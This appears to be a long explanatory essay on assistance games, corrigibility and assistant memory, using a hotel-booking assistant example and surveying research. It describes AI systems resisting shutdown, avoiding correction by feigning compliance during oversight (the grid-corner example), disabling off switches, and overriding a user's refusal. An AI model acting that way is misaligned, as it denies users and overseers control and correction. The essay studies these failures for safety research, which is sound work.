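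In tests with a simulated person, AssistanceZero built about 26% of the house and cut the person's building actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate an expert human helper built about 3%. Real people rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, the imitator 1.7, and an expert human helper 4.0. The raters were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. In one case it had built the walls too high, and after the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest. Rob ought to respond in the same way when Alice cancels one of several similar bookings.

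Unlike the person in this experiment, who could look at a complete and unchanging plan, Alice has no such plan for most of her life and may have no settled preference for Rob to find. The researchers also had to choose a human model for training. They compared eight, most of them based wholly or partly on recordings of 18 building sessions by five people. Models that assumed nearly perfect play predicted real people badly and built too fast, while models that only imitated people built too slowly, so the researchers chose a mixture of the two. To extend the method to chat assistants, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest having one language model play a user with a hidden task and another judge whether the assistant completed it. Everything such an assistant learned about people in training would come from the model playing the user.

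In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) avoid relying on a model of the human. The same human and assistant play many rounds. In each round, the human sees her current preference and acts, the assistant sees only her action and responds, and both receive the shared reward. The researchers give efficient learning procedures for both players. Over time, the players' average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned, where e is the constant 2.718…. The researchers also prove that no efficient procedure can guarantee a larger share, unless randomised algorithms can quickly solve a large class of problems that computer scientists believe to be hard.

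Halving the remaining shortfall per round takes roughly 16 times as many rounds. If the players agree in advance on a code that lets the human signal a change of strategy, four times as many are enough.

These are the first guarantees of their kind, but they require Alice to follow her half of the procedure, which is a lot to expect of her. They also assume that Rob sees the reward after every round. A hotel stay doesn't produce a number, so somebody would have to ask Alice for a rating, and ratings have all the weaknesses of other approval signals. The guarantees cover preferences that change from round to round, but not preferences that change in response to what Rob does. For those, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove basic limits on how well any assistant can learn.

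### An assistant that its user cannot correct

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac describe a game in which the assistant's only goal is the person's goal, but the person still can't achieve it. A person and a robot are building a shape from blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, and each player places one more, starting with the person. The goal is either a wide shape, with both remaining blocks beside the stack, or a tall shape, with one beside it and the other on top.

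Suppose the robot starts out 80% sure that the person wants the tall shape, but she wants the wide one. She puts her block beside the stack. The robot interprets this literally, as the move of someone building alone. Everyone who wanted the wide shape would do that, and so would half of those who wanted the tall one, so the probability it gives the wide shape rises from 20% to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or 33%. It still thinks the tall shape is more likely, so it puts its own block on top. If she had put her block on top, the robot would have been certain that she wanted the tall shape and would have put its block on the side, so she gets the tall shape either way. This happens whenever the robot initially gives the wide shape a probability below one third, and assuming that she is more rational doesn't help.

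The proposed remedy is for the robot to assume that she chose her move with its reaction in mind. If she wanted the tall shape, she would do better to place her block on top, because even a literal-minded robot would then be certain of her goal. A block on the side must therefore mean that she wants the wide shape. With this interpretation, she can get either shape, whatever the robot initially believed. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of such reasoning gives the best possible strategy in games where every goal has its own distinguishing move and the person loses nothing by making it.

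The proof holds in the limit where both players are perfectly rational. A real person who wanted the tall shape might put her block on the side without thinking, and would then get the wide one. Critics had already warned that such robots rely heavily on the assumption that people are trying to teach them. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac answer that the robot responds more to what people do, even if the assumption is wrong. This seems right for someone like Alice, who would use the same assistant every day. She could learn how the robot interprets her moves, whereas with the literal robot there was no move for her to learn.

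If the block game allowed it, she could also just tell Rob which shape she wants. That would solve most everyday cases, although Rob would still need a model of the human to decide how much weight to give her words.

### Whether the assistant has objectives of its own

The shared reward includes no separate benefit for the assistant, so Rob gains nothing by booking a hotel that pays a commission or by staying switched on unless doing so helps Alice. Russell told the 80,000 Hours podcast that this makes Isaac Asimov's rule that a robot should protect its own existence unnecessary, because a machine that serves people will preserve itself when that is useful to them. If Alice had wanted something different, Rob's best strategy would have been different too. The engineer who kept making durable tools after her employer stopped wanting them had a goal of her own, because her work did not change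 when her employer's wishes did.

However, Alice can't change some parts of the design. One is the aim of maximising her reward function, whatever it turns out to be. If she tells Rob to stop guessing what is good for her and just follow orders, Rob will treat that as more evidence about her reward function and weigh it against the rest. She also can't change the starting belief or the human model. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) gives an example in which designers have to supply an average guess at the human's utility function, a rule for how the values of different options are related, and a figure for how noisy the human's choices are.

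These choices can determine what Rob pursues. Suppose two companies build assistants for Alice, and both assistants see her browsing the palace hotel's photographs again. One company's human model assumes that people look at what they intend to buy, while the other's assumes that people often look at what they would never buy. The assistants will form different goals from the same behaviour, though each aims only to give her what she wants.

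In *AI safety without goal-directed behavior* (2019), the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argues that an intelligent system need not pursue goals at all. In the comments, Steven Byrnes asked whether assistance games don't simply assume a system whose goal is for the human to get what they want. Shah agreed that assistance games still involve a goal. He said that a system that maximises a known utility function is clearly goal-directed, while one that maximises no simple utility function is not. A system that is uncertain about its utility function and learns about it from people falls in between. He called it "kind of sort of goal-directed", because it acts on a goal that comes from someone else.

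Byrnes compared two aims: helping a person achieve her goals, and making a racing car go as fast as possible. Both require close study of something outside the system, and he saw no fundamental difference between them. The practical difference is that helping the person doesn't seem to give the system dangerous subgoals, such as resisting shutdown. Shah broadly agreed, but warned that if the system's method of inferring preferences from behaviour is inaccurate, which he thought quite likely, the system will learn some other goal, with possibly catastrophic results.

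Russell's claim therefore holds for the reward in the formal game, but not for everything that determines what the assistant does. The fixed aim of serving Alice is not much of a worry in itself, since people want the same devotion from a butler. The starting belief and the human model matter more, because they determine what counts as serving her, and neither Alice nor Rob chose them. The first principle also leaves designers to decide whose preferences count, since it refers to human preferences in general and not the principal's. The Science Focus article describes a robot that has no preferences of its own but doesn't work for its owner either. A woman comes home hungry and asks her new robot for dinner, and it tells her that people in Somalia need help more urgently and leaves.

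The argument for "own goals" relies on its fourth premise, that a system follows its model of the principal even when there is good evidence that she now wants something else. In Neth's example, Rob does this even though its only aim is Alice's good. Rob concludes that she probably doesn't want the hotel but books it anyway, because the possible gain to her outweighs the possible loss. Russell could still say that Rob is pursuing only her interests. But Alice has a charge on her card for a room she refused, and refusing again would have stopped Rob only if it changed Rob's estimate.

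## Following a person's current wishes versus acting on a stored copy

In Neth's example, Rob treated Alice's refusal as one more piece of evidence, and his other evidence outweighed it. A cruder assistant might follow its notes and book the same room without considering her refusal. Alice pays for an unwanted room in both cases, but the two assistants need different fixes.

The first assistant aims at Alice's current wishes and treats its preference model as evidence about them, while the second works from a stored copy and aims at whatever that describes. In symbols, let θₜ be what Alice wants at time *t*, let *m* be the saved model, and let R be the reward for an action *a*. The assistant that follows her current wishes picks the action with the highest value of

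E[R(*a*; θₜ) | everything Rob has learned up to time *t*]

and the assistant that works from a stored copy picks the action with the highest R(*a*; *m*). The expected value can change whenever Rob learns something about Alice. R(*a*; *m*) changes only when somebody edits *m*.

The two assistants can behave identically for years. With weights of 2 for quiet and −1 for distance, the Garden Hotel scores 0.8 higher than the Station, so both assistants book it on every trip. They can also behave identically when the weights are uncertain. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) shows that when rewards are weighted sums and each decision is independent, the best possible assistant acts on the average of the weights it considers possible. A developer could save that average in a file, delete everything else, and see no change in the bookings until new evidence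 arrived.

Then Alice hurts her knee and tells Rob that she can't walk far. Her weight on distance goes from −1 to −6, so the Garden's lead becomes 2 × 0.5 − 6 × 0.2 = −0.2. The assistant that follows her current wishes switches to the Station, while the one that follows the file keeps booking the Garden. An error in the notes has the same effect as a change of mind. If Rob once misread a complaint and recorded that Alice dislikes small hotels, both assistants will avoid small hotels until she says or does something that contradicts the note. Only an assistant that aims at θₜ has a reason to look for such contradictions.

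### An assistant that assumes Alice never changes

Some formal models of assistance assume that a person's preferences don't change over time. Milli and colleagues, for example, treat the human's reward parameters as fixed, so everything she has ever done is evidence about the same wishes. This assumption is convenient, but an assistant built on it would respond very slowly when she changed her mind.

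Suppose Rob assumes that Alice prefers either large hotels or small ones, and that people book the kind they prefer 80% of the time. Each booking of a large hotel multiplies the odds in favour of "large" by 0.8/0.2 = 4. After 20 bookings, the odds are 4²⁰, or about a trillion to one. Alice now writes that she has come to like small hotels. If Rob thinks 1% of such messages are misleading, each message divides the odds by 99, and six messages still leave "large" slightly ahead.

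When Rob ignored five clear messages earlier, that looked like a sign that its notes had become a goal in themselves. Here Rob ignores six while trying to give Alice what she wants, because its model can't represent a change of mind. The repair is simple in this case. If Rob allows a 1% chance between trips that her taste has changed, the odds before a trip never rise above about 75 to 1, and one clear message outweighs them. But a designer has to make that repair, because a seventh message from Alice would correct only this one belief and not the assumption that her taste stays the same.

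### Internalised goals and goals that point outward

Evan Hubinger and colleagues draw a related distinction for trained neural networks in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). Training adjusts a network until it scores well on an objective that developers chose. If the network comes to pursue a goal, information about the developers' objective can enter the network in two ways. In *internalisation*, training shapes the network's goal until it matches the objective. In *modelling*, the network learns what the objective is, but its own goal may be something else.

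A network that only models the objective can still serve it reliably if the network's goal "points to" that model, so that it pursues whatever the objective turns out to be. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network *corrigibly aligned* ("corrigible" describes a system that lets people correct it or shut it down). An *internally aligned* network has the right goal built in, so it has no incentive to change that goal when it learns more about the objective. Its goal is therefore a stored copy of the objective, even if the copy was perfect when training ended.

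An AI that knows what people want may still pursue a different goal. In one example, developers want a robot to go to corner A of a grid, but the robot's goal is corner B. It will make five trips, and the developers will correct it only during the first two. If it goes to B at once, they will change its goal and it will reach B just once. So it goes to A twice, then to B three times. The robot has an excellent model of what the developers want and uses it to avoid correction.

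The comparison with Alice is imperfect, because the objective in this analysis is whatever the developers trained on. A network that points to "high user ratings" will follow changes in the ratings, but it will follow Alice's wishes only as far as she rates honestly and wisely. The analysis may still help explain the appeal of stored copies. Hubinger and colleagues expect an internalised goal to use the least computing time, because the system doesn't have to find out what the objective is. Goals that point outward may be simpler to describe, because the environment supplies the details. They call the analysis speculative, but the point about time applies to Rob, which can book from a file faster than it can check the file with Alice.

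### Fully updated deference

Even an assistant that aims at Alice's current wishes can stop consulting her. In the off-switch game, Rob's uncertainty about a hotel worth anything from −40 to 60 made asking better than booking. Suppose Rob then studies her reviews and old messages until it believes that the hotel is worth between 10 and 30, with every value equally likely. Booking has an expected worth of 20. Asking is also worth 20, because Rob expects her to say yes whichever value is correct. If she wrongly refuses with probability *e*, and each question costs her *c* in attention, asking is worth

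20(1 − *e*) − *c*

Any chance that the person will answer wrongly, or any drawback to asking, now makes booking at once the better choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, in the extreme case, a robot that is certain of a single reward function should wait for the human only if she is perfectly rational.

This is the problem of *fully updated deference*. Uncertainty gives Rob a reason to defer to Alice, but also a reason to learn. Once Rob has learned all it expects to, it no longer has that reason to defer.

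If the hotel is worth at least 10 to Alice, little harm follows. But suppose its true worth is −15, perhaps because the owner has turned the ground floor into a nightclub. Alice sees the booking and says no. Rob assigns zero probability to any value below 10, and Bayes' rule can't raise a probability from zero. He treats her refusal as a mistake that is equally likely at every value he considers possible. He therefore learns nothing about the hotel from it and still estimates that booking is worth 20.

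If Rob is also estimating how often Alice makes mistakes, it may treat her refusals as mistakes. Starting from an estimate of 1%, weighted as if it came from 100 past answers, five refusals in a row would raise the estimate to nearly 6%, and each further objection would make her seem less reliable. Rob is then following its model despite good evidence that she wants something else, as the fourth premise of the argument for "own goals" requires, even though its only aim is still to please her.

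A little doubt would have been enough to make Rob stop. Suppose he had thought there was a 1% chance that the hotel was worth −15, and that 1% of her answers were wrong. After one refusal, he would think the hotel equally likely to be good or bad. He would still book it, because the expected worth would be 0.5 × 20 − 0.5 × 15 = 2.5. After a second, independent refusal, he would be 99% sure that the hotel was bad, and would stop.

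### Learning first and deciding later

Rob can also avoid deferring while it is still uncertain, if it has another way to find out what Alice wants. With the original range of −40 to 60 and an error rate of 5%, letting Alice decide has an expected value of 18 − 26 × 0.05 = 16.7. If Rob could learn the hotel's exact worth from her private diary and then decide for itself, the expected value would be 18. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had raised this possibility, since a robot with other sources of the same information may prefer to disable its off switch, learn, and then decide. An agent that regards its goal as settled would also treat a human override as interference.

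In *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander illustrates this with a short comic dialogue. An AI wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. The humans argue that it should let them switch it off, because only they know which colour that is. The AI asks them, hears "red", and carries on. It cared about one human preference, which gave it a reason to ask people about that preference but not to obey them.

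Alexander also published an exchange between Russell and Eliezer Yudkowsky about the argument, which Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute had put forward. Russell objected that the AI in the story is completely certain of a terrible goal, which could happen only if its designers had given every better goal a probability of zero. He said a sensible assistant would start by treating many goals as possible, act cautiously, and ask permission. He saw nothing wrong with the AI keeping its switch on to continue observing if this were guaranteed to be harmless. If it might do harm, he argued, the usual reason for asking permission would apply. Yudkowsky replied that an AI stops exploring when it no longer expects to find useful evidence, which can happen long before it is certain. He argued that an AI that foresees reaching that point will protect itself in the meantime.

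Alexander concluded that they disagreed about whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human wishes that nothing could correct. Some defenders of assistance games accept that it could, but blame a bad starting belief, which would harm almost any design. If the starting belief includes the truth, a more capable assistant will make fewer mistakes and will overrule people only when it is right. But Neth objects that designers wanted an off switch so that they wouldn't have to get such details right.

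Zero probabilities also arise more easily than Russell's objection suggests. A model with a fixed list of features gives zero probability to every wish that depends on something else. Suppose Rob's list contains only price and comfort, and Alice must choose among three hotels, each more expensive and more comfortable than the last by the same amounts. She orders the middle one because it has a lift. No weights on price and comfort make the middle hotel the single best choice, because if the first upgrade is worth the money, so is the second. Milli and colleagues use an example with the same structure to show that a robot that acts on estimated weights will never carry out such an order.

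In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots whose models of a person's preferences lacked relevant features obeyed less than they should have, and sometimes did worse than a robot that simply followed every order. Robots whose models included irrelevant features obeyed more, and still did better than the blindly obedient one. Even with a correct model, obedience fell over time until the robot followed only the orders that were best for the person. Milli and colleagues consider this the right long-term result, because a person who sometimes makes mistakes benefits from an assistant that catches them. Until models are much better, they want designers to err on the side of obedience.

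Russell also argued that an AI whose model was 0.1% off, meaning people got 99.9% of the possible benefit, would still serve them much better than they could serve themselves. He is right if error is measured by lost benefit. But a model that omits just one of Alice's wishes, such as the lift, can lose her almost all the value of the trip.

Another hope is that an AI will take a long time to finish learning what people want, and that research on human decision-making will keep improving its models until then. This is plausible for an AI that has to understand everything people value. It helps less with small errands, where an assistant may decide after three trips that another question isn't worth asking.

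Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot that knows Alice's preferences perfectly could still lack a crucial fact that she knows. For example, Rob may know exactly which hotels she likes but not that the conference has moved. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) studies cases like this and shows that an AI can always defer to a fully informed, perfectly rational human, but need never defer when it is fully informed itself. Between these extremes, giving the human more information can make the AI defer less.

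### Carey's faulty robots

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, examines what happens in an assistance game (formerly called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL) when the robot's software contains a mistake. In the basic game, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 in good conditions and −50 in bad ones. Both conditions are equally likely, and the human knows which one holds. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has written a plus sign where a minus sign belongs. A robot with this error values the risky action at 2 in good conditions and 54 in bad ones, so it takes the risk whatever the human says.

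The error and the bad conditions coincide 5% of the time, which lowers the human's average payoff by 2.5. Even a perfect result in every other case would add only 0.95 × 2 = 1.9, so she can't make up the loss. Carey then adds a shutdown command, worth 0 to the human, and tests several ways of making the robot respect it.

| Design | What the faulty robot does | Best average result for the human |
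|---|---|---|
| Shutdown command counts as advice | Ignores it | Negative |
| Robot must obey the command | Shuts down | At least 0.9 |
| Robot must obey, but can avoid places where the command works | Avoids them | Negative |
| Large reward for shutting down | Shuts down, as does a correct robot | 0 |
| Shutting down pays what carrying on would have paid; avoiding the command costs a little | Shuts down | At least 0.9 |
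| The same payment; avoiding the command brings a small gain | Avoids the command | Negative |

When the command is only advice, the robot interprets it through the reward function that contains the error. Forcing the robot to obey works well until it finds a way around the command. Rewarding the robot for shutting down removes its incentive to avoid shutdown, but then a robot with a correct reward function also shuts down and does no work. Under the compensation in the last two rows, called *utility indifference*, the outcome depends on trivial details, such as whether the robot would gain a little by reusing parts of the shutdown button.

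Carey also finds a gap in a safeguard that Milli and colleagues proposed. Their robot obeys every order for a trial period, checks how well its model predicted the orders, and acts independently afterwards only if the predictions were good. But if the robot can't tell two actions apart, and always performs the worse one when it selects either, its predictions will look perfect. If the better action is shutting down, the robot may pass its trial and then ignore every command to stop.

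These games use invented numbers, so they don't measure how often such failures would happen. They show that the proofs about deference assume correct software, whereas people need an off switch most when the software is faulty. Carey therefore proposes a small, separate shutdown module, simple enough for someone to verify its code. The module must be able to override the rest of the system, which must have no incentive to remove, damage or ignore it and should have a slight incentive to keep it. These conditions must hold even if the reward function, the starting belief or the list of actions is wrong. Carey thinks such a design is feasible but doesn't supply one.

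In Rob's case, the closest thing to such a module is the bank's button for freezing Alice's card. The button works no matter how badly Rob misunderstands her. But it meets only Carey's first requirement, because Rob could still reserve a room that she has to pay for on arrival.

### Judging the next act

Some designs avoid the problem by aiming at what the user would want them to do next, rather than at the long-term results she would like. Paul Christiano calls these *act-based agents*. His approval-directed agent Arthur is one example. Others do what the user would tell them to do, or what she would prefer them to do at this step.

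This changes how Rob responds to Alice's refusal. Rob may be sure that she would enjoy the hotel and still predict, correctly, that she doesn't want it booked after she has said no. Christiano argues that such predictions require only a vague understanding of people. Rob needs a detailed model of Alice to know which hotel suits her, but a crude one is enough to know that she wants Rob to ask when in doubt and not to deceive her. If the model starts out roughly right, Alice can correct its remaining errors because Rob asks her and doesn't deceive her.

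Critics answer that a system could learn the wrong general rule about what people approve of, such as "whatever does them the most good", and then overrule Alice for her benefit. Christiano thinks the prediction that Alice would approve of this is so obviously bad that a competent system would notice. That seems right for a single proposal, but it is less reassuring if Rob searches thousands of possible actions for the one with the highest predicted approval, because such a search selects for the model's errors. All act-based agents, like Arthur, also have only as much foresight as the people they serve.

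### Correctability as the only aim

Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, remove the person's preferences from the AI's goal. The system's single overriding aim is to keep the person able to understand, guide, correct and stop it. It uses what it knows about her tastes to carry out her instructions, never as a reason to depart from them.

In one of Potham and Harms's examples, the principal tells the system to throw away all the food in the pantry, and it gives the unexpired tins to a food bank instead. Many people would be pleased, and a preference model might well predict that. Potham and Harms count it as a failure because the system pursued something other than keeping its principal in control, and produced a result she didn't expect. If Alice orders a hotel that Rob expects her to hate, a system designed to keep her in control should warn her, make sure she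 means it, and book the room.

Proponents of making correctability a system's only aim argue that any other goal would give it a reason to resist correction. Max Harms, who developed the idea, also hoped that a nearly correctable system would accept most corrections, so people could fix its remaining flaws. He has since become less confident, because making it fully correctable might require building a very different system. He also abandoned his mathematical definition of the aim after finding that a system could satisfy it by making the world terrible for almost everyone.

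Potham and Harms propose to test whether a system follows new directions from its principal when they conflict with her earlier ones. They would also compare ways of storing what the system knows about her, including a running conversation, a written prompt, a separate memory, and changes to the network's weights. These experiments would come close to testing the fourth premise directly, but the paper reports no results. In October 2025, Harms told Robert Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast that essentially no empirical work had followed from his proposal.

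An obedient system is also only as good as its principal. Potham and Harms want training and oversight for principals, and technical limits on some harmful actions no matter who orders them. Those limits would be sensible, but correctability would then no longer determine everything the system does.

### What following current wishes requires

To follow Alice's current wishes, an assistant needs three things, each of which takes someone's attention: a way for her to correct it as it works, a rule that what she says now overrides the stored record, and no incentive to block her corrections.

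A live channel has to carry Rob's questions as well as Alice's objections, because Alice may not notice an error that she could easily correct. Once Rob is confident, it won't ask enough questions on its own, so a designer has to require some at random. Suppose an outdated note affects ten bookings. If Rob checks each booking with Alice 5% of the time, there is a 40% chance that she sees the error before the tenth has gone through. Checking 20% of the time raises the chance to 89% and means asking two questions on average over the ten bookings. Rob should check expensive or irreversible choices more often, while keeping the total number of questions low enough for Alice to read them.

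If Rob gives priority to her present word, it obeys a refusal even when its model indicates that she is making a mistake. The expected loss can be small. In Neth's example, where 2% of answers are misleading, obeying her lowers a booking's expected value by only 0.32 out of 40. If even 3% of Rob's confident models are wrong as they were about the nightclub hotel, and the room is really worth −15, obedience prevents more loss than it causes on average. Rob can't discover this using a model that rules out the error, so the priority has to be a rule rather than a conclusion Rob reaches case by case.

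Rob may still ask Alice to confirm a refusal that looks like a mistake. With the same figures, Alice would refuse about 12% of bookings, so one extra question after each refusal wouldn't take much of her time. The rule needs an exception for records that Alice has deliberately given priority over her later wishes, as the woman who left her house to her nephew did with her will. If Alice tells Rob never to book a casino hotel, however much she begs, a later request from her shouldn't be enough to override that instruction.

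Ensuring that Rob has no incentive to close the channel takes little of Alice's time, because it is almost entirely up to developers, who have several designs to choose from. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) uses a small set of separate utilities and proves that they make an agent correctable in a version of the off-switch game. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes this approach as a strict ranking of aims that works even if the agent has no uncertainty about what people want. An assistant built this way could therefore be certain about Alice's taste in hotels and still let her switch it off.

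*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) changes the goal itself. The system predicts how much reward each action would bring if it could prevent any update to its goal without losing any reward. It then chooses the action with the highest prediction, without planning beyond the current step. Because the predictions already assume that no update will happen, the system gains nothing by preventing one. Hudson reports that this produced correctable behaviour in simple grid worlds, and in language models that received the altered goal in their prompt. Developers would still have to test an assistant like Rob before trusting it with a payment card. They could give a test copy a confident but outdated profile, make it possible to book without Alice's confirmation, and see whether it does so.

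## Memory systems and how a stored picture of a user becomes wrong

Assistants already on the market keep profiles of their users, and parts of those profiles go out of date, so an experimenter would not have to invent an outdated one. *FORGETMENOT* (2026), a privacy audit, lists seven products with long-term memory, which is on by default in all but Mistral's. The profiles are increasingly plain text. A language model picks out facts and tastes from a conversation, and the service stores them. According to *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the service then usually inserts them before the next conversation, where the model reads them as background.

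### How ChatGPT remembers

OpenAI's *Dreaming*, which announced the newest version in June 2026, describes how ChatGPT's memory developed. In April 2024, ChatGPT began to keep a list of "saved memories". It added entries only during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as a request to remember a trip to Singapore in July. In April 2025, OpenAI added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that reviews past chats and selects what to keep. The 2026 version no longer depends on the list. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* reports that it writes a prose profile, sorted into categories such as work, hobbies and travel, and automatically updates it in the background.

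The profile can draw on uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail as well as conversations, according to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*. Users can open a summary of what ChatGPT may use and type a correction. Under some answers, they can also open a list of the chats, files or emails that contributed, a feature that arrived in May 2026 (Axios, *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal*). The summary omits some of what ChatGPT can draw on, and the list may not show everything that shaped an answer. The option "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT refer to something less often but doesn't delete the source. To remove a saved memory completely, a user has to delete the entry, the chat it came from, and any other file or app that contains it.

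OpenAI tests whether ChatGPT recalls facts about the user, follows preferences (such as giving a vegetarian meatless recipes), and accounts for the passage of time. The Decoder reports that the score for preferences rose from 31.4% with the 2024 system to 71.3% with the 2026 system, and Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives 55.3% for the 2025 system. Recall rose from 41.5% in 2024 to 67.9% in 2025 and 82.8% in 2026. Accuracy on time-sensitive questions rose from 52.2% in 2025 to 75.1% in 2026. The percentages come from the two outlets, whose accounts of what the tests measure and which versions were compared match OpenAI's own text.

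Even the newest system failed to follow a preference in more than a quarter of OpenAI's test cases. The tests also mostly reward using a memory. As OpenAI describes them, none checks whether ChatGPT leaves out a preference that doesn't apply, except when a user has asked it to drop a subject. An assistant that brought Alice's love of quiet hotels into every conversation could score well.

*Reglos* (2026) describes another developer's memory service, which never rewrites the text of a fact. Each fact is stored with a link to the messages it came from and a label showing whether it is the user's belief, an objective fact, or something the assistant said. Each entry also records when the fact holds and when the system learned it. If Alice stops liking small hotels, the service closes the old entry and adds a new one, which preserves the history of her preference. A nightly process then rewrites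 her profile from the facts still current.

### Who writes the notes

Users ask for very few of these notes. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied 80 ChatGPT users who had obtained their data under European privacy law and donated it for research. Only 4% of the 2,050 saved memories followed a message with a request such as "remember" or "note that", and only 25 of the 80 people had ever made such a request. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) similarly found that ChatGPT had made over 95% of 7,051 memory updates on its own.

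Most of the notes were accurate when they were written, though an accurate note can become wrong later. In the study by Dash and colleagues, a model judge with access to each user's history rated 77% of the memories as things the user had stated, word for word or in paraphrase, 14% as logical inferences, and the remaining 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. Some of that 9% may have come from uploaded files that the judge didn't have access to.

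### How a profile drifts

*Model drift* is growing error in a preference model while the person stays the same or changes for reasons unrelated to the system. The simplest cause is an outdated fact. In OpenAI's example, a user who has come home from Singapore asks for takeaway that is still available tonight. ChatGPT, relying on an old memory, lists places open in Singapore at 5:19 on a Sunday morning. The 2026 system is supposed to change "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over. That is feasible because a trip has an end date, but most tastes and needs don't. If Alice's knee gets better, Rob can't learn from her calendar that she can walk to the venue again.

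A profile can also turn a single remark into a lasting trait. One person in the study by Dash and colleagues asked for "bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT recorded that the user likes Nirvana. That is a fair guess, but the person could have been choosing music for somebody else's party. In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) gave 12 models three facts about an invented person and set tasks such as choosing a birthday present or describing the person's apartment. Depending on the model, between 35% and 49% of its claims about the person were stereotypes or inventions, as judged by another model whose ratings agreed closely with a human's. Describing an apartment from three facts requires making things up, so these figures overstate how often a model would store a guess. On the most concrete tasks, such as choosing the present, the rate was still about 27%.

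Repeated summarising strips out qualifications. *Memory Is a Derivation* (Liu and Zhao, 2026) gives an example from a test dataset in which a woman aspires to found a sports academy, but the stored memory says she is actively building it. Liu and Zhao also followed memories through several rounds of rewriting. With the model Gemma, errors about when something happened rose from 8.4% of memories to 69.7% by the fourth round, and errors about whether something was planned, uncertain or done rose from 15.8% to 78.1%. The mix of memories and some settings also changed between rounds, so rewriting may not explain the whole increase. Details can disappear too, as in *MemTrace* (2026), where a note that a user had opened a car maintenance shop became a note about "a shop".

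A more controlled experiment used notes about tasks instead of people. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) started with 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without notes. The model then wrote lessons from the correct solutions, updating the lessons after each puzzle. By the tenth round, it could solve only about half of the same puzzles. When it wrote the lessons from all the solutions at once, it still solved all 19.

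*What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) explains that a system that keeps the original records can recover a detail that a summary dropped, while a system that summarises its own summaries loses more detail over time. Suppose Alice likes quiet hotels "only on work trips", and each rewrite has a 95% chance of keeping those words. If Rob rewrites the previous night's profile every night, the chance that they survive 30 nights is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. If Rob starts from the original note each time, as the Reglos service does, the chance that the profile includes them is 95% on any given night.

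Sometimes the note is correct but the assistant applies it in the wrong setting. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) includes a user who likes to decide quickly once a workable option appears, and an assistant may wrongly apply that preference to other people or to a group decision. In *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), an interview study of AI companion users, one person wanted an iced drink to cool down, and the companion reminded them to avoid cold things. Another companion interrupted a life-or-death role-play scene to soothe a fear of thunder it had on record. Correcting the text of such a note wouldn't help, because it lacks a limit on when it applies.

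The remaining cause of drift is that an assistant treats its own inference or suggestion as new evidence about the user. Suppose that each booking of a large hotel multiplies the odds that Alice prefers large hotels by 4, as in the earlier example. If Rob starts from even odds, one booking makes Rob 80% sure. Rob writes down "prefers large hotels" and later counts the note twice as fresh evidence, each time giving it the weight of another booking. The odds are now 64 to 1, so Rob is more than 98% sure, although Alice has made only one booking.

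*Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar error. In one scenario, an assistant proposes to decline all future sales pitches, and the user either accepts or moves on without answering. When a pitch arrives weeks later, the assistant should decline it in the first case and ask in the second. The researchers wrote 160 scenarios and gave credit only when an assistant got both cases right. Across four models and six memory set-ups, the best combination scored 23%. The best score with access to the whole conversation was 14%. Adding the text of the assistant's proposals to memory often made matters worse. With one combination of model and memory system, the assistant went from carrying out 26% of ignored proposals to carrying out 53%.

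### Tests of remembering and tests of restraint

Widely used benchmarks such as LoCoMo and LongMemEval test whether an assistant can find facts scattered over many conversations, including facts that have since changed. *EverMemOS* (2026) reports that adding a user profile to a record of past events raised accuracy on a personalisation benchmark from 43.93% to 53.25%. *DynamicMem* (2026) traced over 93% of the assistant failures it examined to what the memory system supplied, and the rest to the model that wrote the answer.

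A memory system can recall information well and still fail to leave a memory unchanged when it should. Two of the systems that Chen and colleagues tested scored 75% on standard tests of updated facts or changing preferences, but passed only 11% and 23% of the paired cases about accepted and ignored proposals.

PersistBench tests whether a model can keep memories from influencing answers when they shouldn't. Each of its 500 items combines about ten memories with a question. In 200 items, the memories come from one part of the user's life and are irrelevant to a question about another, and the model fails if they distort its answer. In another 200, the memories contain the user's beliefs or self-image, and the question calls for an objective answer. The last 100 can't be answered well without a memory, so a model can't succeed by ignoring all of them. Pulipaka and colleagues tested 18 models,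 most of them released in 2025. The median failure rate was 53% on items with irrelevant memories, 97.8% on items with beliefs or self-image, and 16.5% on items that needed a memory.

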